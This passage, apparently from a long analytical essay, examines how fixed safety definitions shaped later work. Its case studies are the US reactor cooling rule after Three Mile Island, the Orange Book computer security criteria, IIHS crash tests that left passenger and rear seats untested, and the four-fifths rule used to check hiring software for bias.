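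The rule and its related design categories did some harm themselves, though, because people could cite their limits. From 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, opposed this, partly because the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, the official category for events considered too unlikely to design a plant for. The requirement stalled. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures from the sensors in the core. Pigford doubted that this argument mattered much, since the sensors had enough range and the fault lay in the display, but an industry body had still used a safety definition as a reason not to do safety work.

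The NRC had a similar device. In 1976 its independent advisory committee recommended further study of various accidents, including unlikely ones, before unit 2 went into commercial operation. The staff classed this as a "generic issue", one that affected many plants, which allowed them to license each plant without settling it. Unit 2 got its licence in 1978.

Most likely, engineers already shared an outlook that the rule then made harder to challenge. This is a weaker claim than saying the rule caused the neglect, and the evidence for it comes from a single accident. Pigford complained that the commission had questioned hardly anyone from companies unconnected with the accident, and the commission admitted that it had not examined the industry as a whole.

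### The correction, and what is left of the rule

The parts of the system that involved people changed quickly after the accident. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect plants and improve training. By November 1980 the NRC had gathered its new requirements into one list. Each shift had to include someone with engineering training in how accidents develop. Control rooms needed a reliable indication of whether relief valves were open, and a meter showing how close the water was to boiling. Manufacturers had to improve and repeat their small-break calculations. A test reactor in Idaho, which had run its first large-break experiment with nuclear fuel only in December 1978, switched mostly to small breaks and transients.

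Utilities also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to instrument readings without first identifying the type of accident. NRC investigators had concluded that the operators would have prevented the accident if they had followed their procedure for a loss of coolant. But the operators did not know for more than two hours that they were losing coolant, so they had no reason to use that procedure.

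Risk assessment took much longer to adopt. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant operator to look for weak points in its plant, and nearly all of them used Rasmussen's kind of analysis. The NRC adopted a general policy of using such analysis across its regulation in 1995, twenty years after the final version of his study. A severe accident evidently sped up the changes that could be bought or taught, but the way the regulator reasoned did not change until most of the people involved had moved on or retired.

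The large-break rule remained in place through all this. As of July 2026, the eCFR text still had the 2,200 °F, 17 percent and 1 percent limits, along with the definition limited to pipes. Since a 1988 amendment, companies may use either Appendix K's pessimistic assumptions or a more realistic calculation that accounts for its own uncertainty. Most of the correction was therefore made outside the old rule, through new requirements for training, instruments and risk analysis.

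Attempts to change the limits themselves have failed. Two petitions argued that 2,200 °F was too high to be safe. The NRC combined them in October 2010, responded more than ten years later (NRC, 2021), and kept the limit. A petition from the opposite direction, reproduced by FR Tracker, asked the agency to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and instead cap the share of fuel rods that may rupture, at 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one. The NRC refused that too, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025).

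The agency's own staff also failed to change the rule. They published a replacement in 2014 and sent the commissioners a finished version two years later. In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016) asked the commissioners to approve it. A decade later, section 50.46 still does not include the amendment. This is the closest the nuclear case comes to lock-in in the economists' sense, since the definition outlasted a replacement that the agency's own staff had prepared. It is harder to say that the delay did damage, because a plant that can survive the largest break has cooling capacity to spare in other accidents. At Three Mile Island, the cooling equipment worked until people turned it down.

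Laboratory habits have also persisted. Companies now want to leave fuel in reactors for longer, but such fuel may crumble and spill out of its cladding in an accident. Armstrong and colleagues traced the experiments on this danger at Studsvik in Sweden, Halden in Norway and Oak Ridge in Tennessee back to earlier furnace tests at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Those tests heated the fuel by 5 °C a second, a rate that came from early studies of brittle cladding and does not match the temperatures in a real loss-of-coolant accident. Later researchers kept the same rate, so their results may not apply to every such accident.

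The biggest challenge to the rule so far came in May 2025, when the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and focus on "credible, realistic risks". In November 2025, according to PolicyRisk, draft NRC guidance allowed for treating breaks at some locations as too unlikely to count in the basic design. The main proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed in July 2026. It would sort accidents by numerical thresholds, let companies propose risk-based alternatives to prescriptive limits, and add requirements on crumbling fuel.

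This is closer to Rasmussen's approach than to the AEC's, and it would allow regulators to give a likely small leak more weight than a very unlikely large one. It also depends on accurate probability estimates, including the chance that operators will misunderstand what they see. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final version for 23 November 2026. It was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a much narrower measure, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order.

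## The Orange Book and the early definition of computer security

The US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover, in August 1983 and reissued it with revisions in December 1985. It treated computer security mainly as a matter of keeping secrets. Nuclear companies had to meet the cooling rule to get a licence, but American computer makers could ignore the Orange Book if they were willing to lose government sales. Even so, some began building to it before the department had finished writing it.

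### Secrets on a shared machine

Early computers ran one user's program at a time, and a military agency could keep the machine in a locked vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from terminals in different buildings, so a user without clearance might reach a classified file. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) highlights a 1967 conference speech by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Peters pointed out that several products on the market kept one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. The emphasis on secrecy therefore began as a response to a real gap in these products.

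An Air Force panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported in 1972 that every team that had tried to break into existing systems had succeeded. It estimated that being unable to keep material of different classifications safely on one machine cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed a security kernel, a core of software that checks every attempt to reach data and is small enough for people to analyse completely. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research contractor MITRE, wrote a mathematical model of the rules such a kernel should enforce.

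At first the Air Force expected to order secure computers from contractors. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, replaced this plan in the late 1970s with one that the industry disliked less. The government would publish criteria, vendors would meet them in their ordinary products, and a government centre would rate the products. That centre, later called the National Computer Security Center, opened inside the NSA in 1981.

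### What the classes required

The Orange Book sorted products into seven classes. The right-hand column shows how many evaluations the centre completed, including repeat evaluations of new versions, based on yearly figures in Lipner's history.

| Class | What a product needed beyond the class below | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach C1 | – |
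| C1 | Passwords, and controls that let users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | A log of each person's actions, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, and access control by clearance | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and a more carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | No new features, but mathematical proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

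The biggest step is from C2 to B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may open it, which is called discretionary access control. From B1 upwards, the computer also compares the file's label with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result. This is called mandatory access control, and the centre thought it was right for any secure computer.

Assurance, the grounds for believing that the features work, also rises with the class. For the lower classes it comes mostly from testing. Early plans for the top class called for proving the program code itself correct, but the drafters settled for proof of the design. Proving code was slow. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a project on which highly trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. At that speed, one person would need more than 30 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, about the size of one that a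 vendor later built.

Each class combined a fixed set of security features with a fixed level of assurance. A buyer could ask for "B2" without knowing what it required, but a vendor got no credit for a simple product with very strong assurance, or for protections the book did not list.

### The altered file

Suppose a military computer holds a Top Secret list of fuel deliveries, and one of its users is a clerk with only Confidential clearance. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) lets users read a file only if their clearance is at least as high as its label, and write to it only if their clearance is no higher than the label. The second rule stops a program run by a general from copying the list into a file that the clerk can read.

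Under these rules the clerk cannot read the list but may overwrite it, which could send the fuel to the wrong base even though the list stays secret. The file's owner could still use the discretionary controls to shut the clerk out, so the Orange Book did offer some protection against tampering. The clearance rules offered none, although they distinguished the higher classes from the lower ones.

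Service outages got even less attention. From B1 upwards, testers had to check that an unauthorised user could not make the system stop responding to others, but the classes did not grade how well a system kept running. The Department of Defense stated its priority openly in the statement of purpose, which gives "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data".

The book's classes were also explicitly meant for stand-alone systems, as Marvin Schaefer, one of the book's architects, confirmed in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) reported that none of the computers the centre had rated by the end of 1990 included network software in the rated version. Adding such software could formally void the rating. The centre had published a companion volume on networks, the Red Book, in 1987,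 but its advice on combining rated products had not proved very useful.

### Building for government sales

The Defense Department began holding seminars for vendors in July 1979, four years before the Orange Book appeared, and many major firms discussed their designs informally with its experts. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a leading computer maker, conceived a secure kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. This is a fairly pure case of anticipatory compliance, although the reward was a sale rather than legal permission.

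The first public draft, in May 1982, named real products as likely members of each class. Its examples for C2 included RACF, an IBM program that controlled access to mainframe files. The drafters later removed the examples, and in 1984 RACF received only a C1. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed the lower rating to IBM's decision not to block access to leftover data in reused storage, because its engineers thought blocking it would slow the machine too much. A competing product that blocked access to such data received a C2.

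The Orange Book's wording also caused surprises. Evaluators and vendors argued over which parts of a system counted as "named objects" that needed access controls. Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents for C2 and B1, though the book asked for little at those levels, and vendors hired people to write papers that their own programmers did not use. Officials decided what the vague words meant, whereas in Edelman's account of civil rights law, employers decided and judges followed them. Early preparation gave vendors less control over the definition than they had expected.

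The centre expected vendors to get a C2 rating for what they already sold, add labels to reach B1, and then do the serious work at B2 and above. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, another chapter of the same 1991 National Academies study, reports that the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year and had rated 20 systems by late October 1990. Of these, 14 were in the C classes, three at B1, two at B2 and one at A1.

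By then the government had also tried to create demand for systems with lower security ratings. A directive of July 1987 required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2-level controls by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. Its slogan was "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the directive worked more or less by default, since most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation and agencies could hardly buy anything else. But by his figures, 46 of the 76 evaluations finished after 1992, so much of the work was evidently unfinished at the deadline.

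### Clark, Wilson and the National Research Council

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney, published a comparison of military and commercial security policies. They argued that a business usually cares most about integrity, meaning that nobody changes its data improperly. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, summarizes this requirement as applying even to users with permission to change the data. A bookkeeper needs access to the accounts, so a clearance check does not stop them from stealing.

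Clark and Wilson took their remedy from accounting practice. They proposed that users change important data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, and that companies divide tasks so that the person who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. An access rule based on secrecy labels does not provide for either requirement.

That October, the centre co-sponsored a workshop on integrity, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes as a response to their paper. But three years later, it told the National Research Council that integrity criteria would be premature because nobody had written a formal model for them. The council found this inconsistent, because the Orange Book itself did not require a match with a formal model below B2, and most rated systems in commercial use were below that level.

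The council's study, *Computers at Risk* (1991), included five incidents typical of a corporate security officer's work. In one, an employee reduced certain customers' bills in return for a fee. None involved a user getting past an access control, so the strongest Orange Book protections would have been largely irrelevant. An appendix, the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), called the standard "only an interim stage" and listed its weak treatment of integrity, networks and the separation of duties.

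The National Research Council committee wanted broader criteria but would not recommend starting again. Companies had invested heavily in operating systems that met the Orange Book, and the committee saw this as a reason to avoid anything that would undercut their investment. It proposed keeping the C2 and B1 requirements and adding to them. It thought the Red Book, which was too new to have attracted much investment, could change more freely. Switching costs influenced the committee even though it already knew what the definition lacked.

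Europe had invested less in the American scheme, and the centre did not evaluate foreign vendors' products. In 1990, only three years after Clark and Wilson's paper, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom circulated a draft of their own criteria. It rated features separately from assurance and had categories for integrity, availability and network security.

### Slow ratings and impatient buyers

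Products in the top classes were already struggling commercially. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to get an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell moved it to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than B3, so the company dropped the formal proofs. Blacker, a set of devices to secure a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

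DEC's kernel, which had almost 50,000 statements of code, reached full outside testing in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save development time, DEC had also left out support for Ethernet, the common way of linking office computers, and potential users complained. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small, partly because export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have hindered sales even to NATO allies.

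Ordinary products had timing problems too. Vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, evaluation came late in that cycle, and the rating often arrived after a newer version had replaced the one evaluated. The National Academies chapter attributes some of the delay to evaluators who had little experience building complex systems. It also describes evaluation as expensive for vendors but gives no dollar figure.

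Meanwhile, buyers could choose products that had no rating. The committee collected 30 government requests for bids from 1989, of which 13 asked for compliance with federal security standards and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no suitable machine met it. It also adopted a Sybase database before the centre had finished its criteria for databases. Sybase, a software company, had spent five years building the database to B1 requirements.

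Evaluation made secure products late and expensive, so agencies bought something newer and cheaper, and the small market that remained pushed the price up further. MacKenzie and Pottinger call this a vicious circle. A military email system built on the Bell–LaPadula model also proved almost unusable in a Navy trial, according to Lipner, and by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls.

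An international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme in 1999. It largely followed the European approach of rating features and assurance separately. But its evaluations still required a lot of paperwork, and independent researchers soon showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme replaced broad evaluations of operating systems with narrow tests of particular features.

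The Department of Defense's *Information Assurance (IA)* (2002) formally cancelled the Orange Book on 24 October 2002. The new directive required integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and covered networks. A spokesperson quoted in Nextgov's *DOD operating under IA directive* (2003) attributed the change largely to the department's growing dependence on connected systems, particularly networks of desktop computers. The cancellation came 15 years after Clark and Wilson's paper, but the Common Criteria had already replaced the Orange Book for rating products.

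### Did the standard hold security back?

On one reading, the Orange Book took up a decade of the best security work while threats moved to networks. Lipner comes close to this view, judging that the standard led much of the research community's effort, and some of the vendors', into "blind alleys" such as mandatory controls and the formal models behind them. He reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later ran DEC's project, so he knows first-hand how much effort the standard required, though he is also explaining the failure of something he worked on for years.

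MacKenzie and Pottinger add an example from Walker, the official who had started the programme. The centre made researchers convert their proof software to run on Multics, the time-sharing system it used, just as others were moving to stand-alone machines. Walker complained that this used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology. By the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million computers and 10,000 local networks. Yet in 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

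This is better evidence of crowding out than anything in the nuclear case, because people regretted specific work they had done for the standard. It still does not show that they would otherwise have worked on integrity or networks. Blacker, which went through the same process, was a network project. The preoccupation with secrecy also predated the Orange Book, much as reactor designers were planning for large pipe breaks before the cooling rule.

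The other reading is that lock-in failed because the market bypassed the standard. Sales support this reading, since customers could buy unrated computers without a change in the law, and manufacturers stopped developing high-security products when those products lost money. A definition that most customers can ignore has little influence on them, even if the officials who maintain it refuse to change it.

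But the buyers who avoided the Orange Book wanted newer machines, lower prices and compatibility with what they already owned. They were seldom looking for a broader kind of security, and the National Academies committee believed that most of them had too little protection of any kind. Their choices therefore limited the standard's influence without directing much effort to the harms it left out. Lock-in held among the officials, evaluators and specialists who depended on the scheme, but was weak outside that group.

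The standard did improve some ordinary products. In 1980 most commercial systems had no security features, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files, and many people in the field credited government policy. Lipner notes that the features required for C2 are now common, but leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Some of those features also helped with harms that the Orange Book neglected. A C2 system had to log who opened or deleted which file, and corporate investigators wanted better logs more than anything else. The employee who cut customers' bills for a fee was authorized to open the billing file, so no access control would have stopped him, but a log could have recorded when he did it.

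## Car crash tests and the side of the car that was not tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit that crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside. Car insurers fund it, and no law requires carmakers to do well in its tests. But its awards, Top Safety Pick and Top Safety Pick+, give carmakers something to advertise, and many have redesigned cars to win them. Researchers can check the effect of these tests more directly than the effect of a reactor rule or a computer security standard, because they can crash both the tested and untested sides of the same model and compare the results.

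### A quarter of the car's width

In 1995 IIHS began its moderate overlap test, in which a car hits a crushable aluminium barrier at 40 mph with 40 percent of its width, on the driver's side. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Most early cars were rated marginal or poor. By 2012 nearly every model was rated good, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. According to Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012), IIHS attributed nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats to small overlaps, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as another vehicle, a tree or a pole.

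IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) set out a new test for these crashes. The speed stayed at 40 mph, but the barrier was rigid and only 25 percent of the car's width struck it. This test is harder because the barrier often misses the car's main front structure, so the compartment around the driver has to take much of the force. IIHS again tested only the driver's side.

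Most of the first 11 models tested, all luxury cars, did badly. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among those rated poor. The test caught many carmakers unprepared, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts*, and some former Top Safety Picks now got poor ratings. Carmakers therefore redesigned their cars in response to a published test rather than in anticipation of one.

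For 2013, a car needed a good or acceptable small overlap rating to earn Top Safety Pick+, and IIHS found only 13 that qualified at the start of the award year. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The manufacturers most often strengthened the occupant compartment, sometimes by using a different material or adding a few millimetres of thickness.

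### Seven small SUVs

IIHS had started with the driver's side because every car has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. To find out how a passenger would fare, a team led by IIHS engineer Becky Mueller crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One of the seven performed at a good level. The third column of the table compares each car's intrusion (how far the crash pushed its structure into the space where people sit) with the result on the driver's side.

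| Model | Did both sides look alike under the bumper cover? | Passenger-side crash compared with driver-side crash | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Yes | Slightly more intrusion | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Yes | Almost the same intrusion, but the dummy's head slid between the front airbags | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Yes | Slightly more intrusion | Acceptable |
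| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Yes | Much more intrusion | Acceptable |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Yes | Much more intrusion | Marginal |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | No | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | No | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened | Poor |

"One in seven" somewhat exaggerates the problem. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between crashes, which leaves four of the seven cars with a large structural difference between the two sides. Cars are also never quite symmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, name greater intrusion as the main reason the ratings differed. The Forester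 and the CX-5 are perhaps the most telling, because the difference between their sides wasn't visible. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side alone.

Mueller's team also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of two of the models, the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned good ratings. Mueller was not surprised, because carmakers design many models for sale worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the right side, where the driver sits. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so nobody rewarded carmakers for passing it on the right.

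This comparison is unusually good evidence that a test can shape a design. The same RAV4 protected both sides in the type of crash that testers ran on both sides, but only one side in the type they ran on one. However, the comparison covers only two car models. A wider impact also involves more of the car's main front structure, so some of the symmetry may have come from ordinary car design.

Meier's *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, written for the website Cars.com, quotes a statement in which Toyota said it had improved the driver's side immediately instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides. Its newer designs, starting with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both sides. Hyundai credited the Tucson's result to a full redesign; the previous Tucson had earned a poor rating even on the driver's side. Nissan and Subaru said they were reviewing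 the results.

IIHS had also encouraged the shortcut. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said it had told carmakers to deal with the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. The advice was defensible, because a carmaker that waited for a full redesign would have kept selling cars that protected neither side. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014, although IIHS does not say how many of those crashes were small overlaps.

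### The passenger-side rating

IIHS said in June 2016 that it might start rating the passenger side, and it published the first ratings 16 months later. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) describes a test almost identical to the original, except that the barrier is on the right and a second dummy sits in the passenger seat. Ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. No car's structure was rated poor or marginal, and the most common fault was now an airbag that did not protect the passenger's head reliably. Some asymmetry remained, as in the Mazda 6, whose door pillar moved in nine inches on the passenger side and five on the driver's side. The dummies showed no sign of likely injury, however, and the car earned a good rating.

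These were newer cars and different models from the seven SUVs, so the two groups do not make a clean before-and-after comparison. They still offer an example of anticipatory compliance. Mueller noticed that many of the midsize cars had improved passenger airbags, apparently designed for two tests. One was the IIHS test, which had been only a possibility when the 2016 study came out. The other was an angled crash that the federal government was still considering for its own ratings. Here, early preparation gave people broader protection because the test that carmakers expected covered more than the old one.

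Starting with the 2018 awards, Top Safety Pick+ required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating. Some carmakers redesigned their cars, while others made smaller fixes. The Autopian gives the example of the Jeep Wrangler, which since the 2022 model has had a large bracket hanging below the passenger side of its frame, to the annoyance of off-road drivers. By March 2023, nearly every car that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

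Good ratings also seem to save lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of cars rated good on the driver side were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The risk was 11 percent lower in cars rated acceptable and 5 percent lower in cars rated marginal. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving.

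The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger than 12 percent, because federal records do not identify those crashes and the study had to include all frontal crashes. But cars with good ratings may also have been newer designs with other improvements that the adjustments would not account for. The study leaves out passengers, so it cannot show how much harm the five-year delay on their side caused.

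### The back seat

The moderate overlap test had a similar gap, with a dummy in the driver's seat and nobody in the back. This was reasonable in 1995, when the main danger in such a crash was that the front of the compartment would collapse, well away from people in the back. Carmakers then strengthened the compartment until it barely deformed in the test. They also gave the front seats airbags and better belts, with pretensioners that tighten the belt as a crash begins and force limiters that let it out slightly before it can break ribs. In 2022, fewer than half of new models had these advanced belts in the back, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022).

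*Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics*, by Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian, describes the 32 full crash tests IIHS ran to work out what to measure in the rear seat. In December 2022, IIHS added a dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old to its moderate overlap test, in the seat behind the driver. The first 15 small SUVs it tested had all been rated good in the original test, but in the revised one two were rated good and nine poor. In later rounds, four of 13 midsize SUVs were rated good (IIHS, *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*), as were one of seven midsize cars (IIHS, *Honda Accord shines while other midsize cars struggle in rear-seat safety test*) and none of five small cars (IIHS, *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test*).

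IIHS is a private body and can change a test without a legislature or a formal rulemaking, which helps explain why its corrections took less time than those to the reactor cooling rule. It introduced the revised test a year sooner by using a rough measure of chest injury while it was still checking a better one. When IIHS (2024) switched to the better measure, the ratings of five models rose and those of eight fell. IIHS (2026) requires a good rating in the revised test for either of its awards, whereas an acceptable rating was enough for the basic award the year before.

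Several carmakers responded quickly. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) reports that the Hyundai Sonata went from the lowest rating in 2023 to the highest by the 2025 model, after Hyundai added pretensioners and force limiters to the rear seat belts. Nissan changed the belts in the Kicks twice after it was rated poor in 2025. IIHS's *2026 Nissan Kicks* rates cars with the first set of changes marginal. Potter's *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS's Updated Crash Test* (October 2026) reports that cars built after June 2026 have the second set and are rated good.

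Others still fall short of a good rating. In the same round of results, the redesigned Audi Q3 was rated poor even after Audi modified its rear belts, and the Chevrolet Trailblazer was rated marginal. The RAV4, the worst of the seven SUVs in 2016, was rated acceptable as a hybrid and marginal as a plug-in hybrid. As of March 2026, 63 models had won awards, up from 48 a year earlier, but none was a minivan, the type of vehicle most clearly meant for carrying children in the back.

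### Less safe or only further behind

This evidence shows that carmakers neglected the front passenger's side relative to the driver's side, but it doesn't show that the untested seats got worse. For the front passenger's side, IIHS compared the two sides of the same cars rather than the passenger's side before and after 2012. The changes it describes strengthened the driver's side, and it reports no case of a carmaker weakening the passenger's side.

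There is more data on the back seat, and more disagreement. IIHS often repeats a finding from *Rear seat safety* (Durbin, Jermakian and colleagues, 2015) that in cars from model year 2007 onwards, the risk of a fatal injury is 46 percent higher for belted people in the back than in the front. Because this figure compares the two rows, it rises when the front seat gets safer, even if nothing changes in the back. Durbin and colleagues also found that belted people in the back had the lowest risk of serious injury in the newest cars, at 0.3 percent of those in crashes bad enough to need a tow truck. IIHS says that the back seat has not become less safe.

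The 46 percent is probably too high as well. Kahane (2017), in *Fatality Reduction by Seat Belts in the Center Rear Seat*, reanalysed the risk for the federal road safety agency by comparing belted people in the same vehicle. For model years 2007 to 2015, he estimated that the risk in the outer rear seats was 10 percent higher than the driver's. The margin of error ran from 3 percent lower to 25 percent higher, so the difference could be chance. The trend did match the one Durbin and colleagues described, since the back had been about 6 percent safer in models from 1990 to 2002. In frontal crashes, the kind IIHS was testing, rear passengers in cars were still safer than drivers, but their relative risk rose from 0.62 in data from 1975 to 1985 to 0.84 in data from 1990 to 2014. *The Crash Injury Risk to Rear Seated Passenger Vehicle Occupants* (2020), a Virginia Tech dissertation, found signs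 that this relative risk was still rising in models from 2007 onwards.

Meanwhile, the risk of death fell in every seat. Kahane estimates that it fell 56 percent overall between the late 1950s and 2012, and he credits seat belts, airbags, electronic stability control and other federal standards. Carmakers also made some safety improvements to the back seat without any incentive from crash tests. They began fitting shoulder belts in the middle rear seat in 1994, eight years before Congress ordered them to.

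The best argument that rear passengers were actually harmed is mechanical. A stiffer front end keeps the compartment from collapsing, but it also stops the car more abruptly. Airbags and force limiters cushion people in the front, but most people in the back have neither. Sahraei, Digges and colleagues (2014), in *High strength steels, stiffness of vehicle front-end structure, and risk of injury*, simulated a Ford Taurus hitting a wall at 35 mph with a small belted dummy in the back. Making the front end about 2.4 times as stiff, roughly the average change in American test cars between 1982 and 2010, raised the dummy's risk of a serious head injury from 4.8 to 24.2 percent and its risk of a serious chest injury from 9.1 to 11.8 percent. They also cite earlier work by Sahraei and Digges which found that the absolute risk to rear passengers had increased in real crashes.

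If that is right, protecting the driver made the back seat more dangerous, however much carmakers spent on back-seat safety. In the two-task model, this would be a positive γ caused by physics rather than a shared budget. A 56 percent fall in deaths would not rule it out, because more belt use and fewer rollovers could easily mask the effect of a harder jolt in the back. But the simulation changed only one feature of one car. The stiffening it imitates also began 13 years before the first IIHS test, so the tests can be only part of the cause.

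The rear seat's disadvantage is clearest for older passengers. Among belted people aged 50 and over, Kahane found a 16 percent higher risk of death in the outer rear seats than in the front passenger seat, a statistically significant difference. Researchers had reported a much larger gap for the same age group in 2005, 17 years before IIHS put a dummy in the back seat.

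## Hiring software and the narrow legal test for bias

Many American employers use software to decide which applicants to interview. These products may score questionnaires, analyse recorded video answers, or have applicants play short computer games. Vendors often check them for bias with a ratio that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough guide for their own enforcement. The lock-in claim is usually that work on bias takes effort away from work on autonomy or deception. Hiring software raises a narrower possibility, that one measure of bias has displaced better ones.

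### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact is the form of discrimination in which a test that looks neutral screens out one group much more than another without good reason. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. It compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through:

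impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group

If an employer selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under the rule in the guidelines' section *Information on impact* (EEOC, 2010), so they could question this employer's selections.

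The same section allows exceptions in both directions, partly because the ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. These invented examples show why that number matters.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | Unlikely |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Easily |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Practically impossible |
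| 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.92 | Unlikely |

Agencies could overlook the second case because its numbers are so small, and could act on the third even though its ratio is above 0.8. The fourth case has the best ratio, but that employer rejects women five times as often as men. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio generally changes if one counts rejections instead of selections.

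They also explain why the ratio is not the legal definition of discrimination. In court, the plaintiff normally has to show a statistically significant gap, using an appropriate comparison group. For female firefighters in Brooklyn, that group might be the women of the whole city or only those of the borough. The employer can then defend its practice as a business necessity, and the plaintiff can reply that another method would have worked as well with less harm. Whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule therefore doesn't determine whether it wins in court.

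Another provision in the guidelines came to matter for software. If a hiring process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies don't normally expect the employer to validate its parts by showing that each test is related to job performance. An employer with a good ratio could therefore usually avoid showing that its test worked.

### From enforcement guide to software feature

In April 2019, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold automated tests of job applicants (*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2019). Fifteen mentioned bias, seven discussed compliance or adverse impact, and three named the four-fifths rule. Every company that made concrete claims about removing bias aimed for similar selection rates across groups, in line with the rule.

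Two of the vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, said they trained a model to predict which applicants would do well, then compared the results for different groups. If one group's ratio was too low, they removed the inputs most closely linked to sex or race, or gave them less weight, and compared the results again. They did this before any real applicant took the test.

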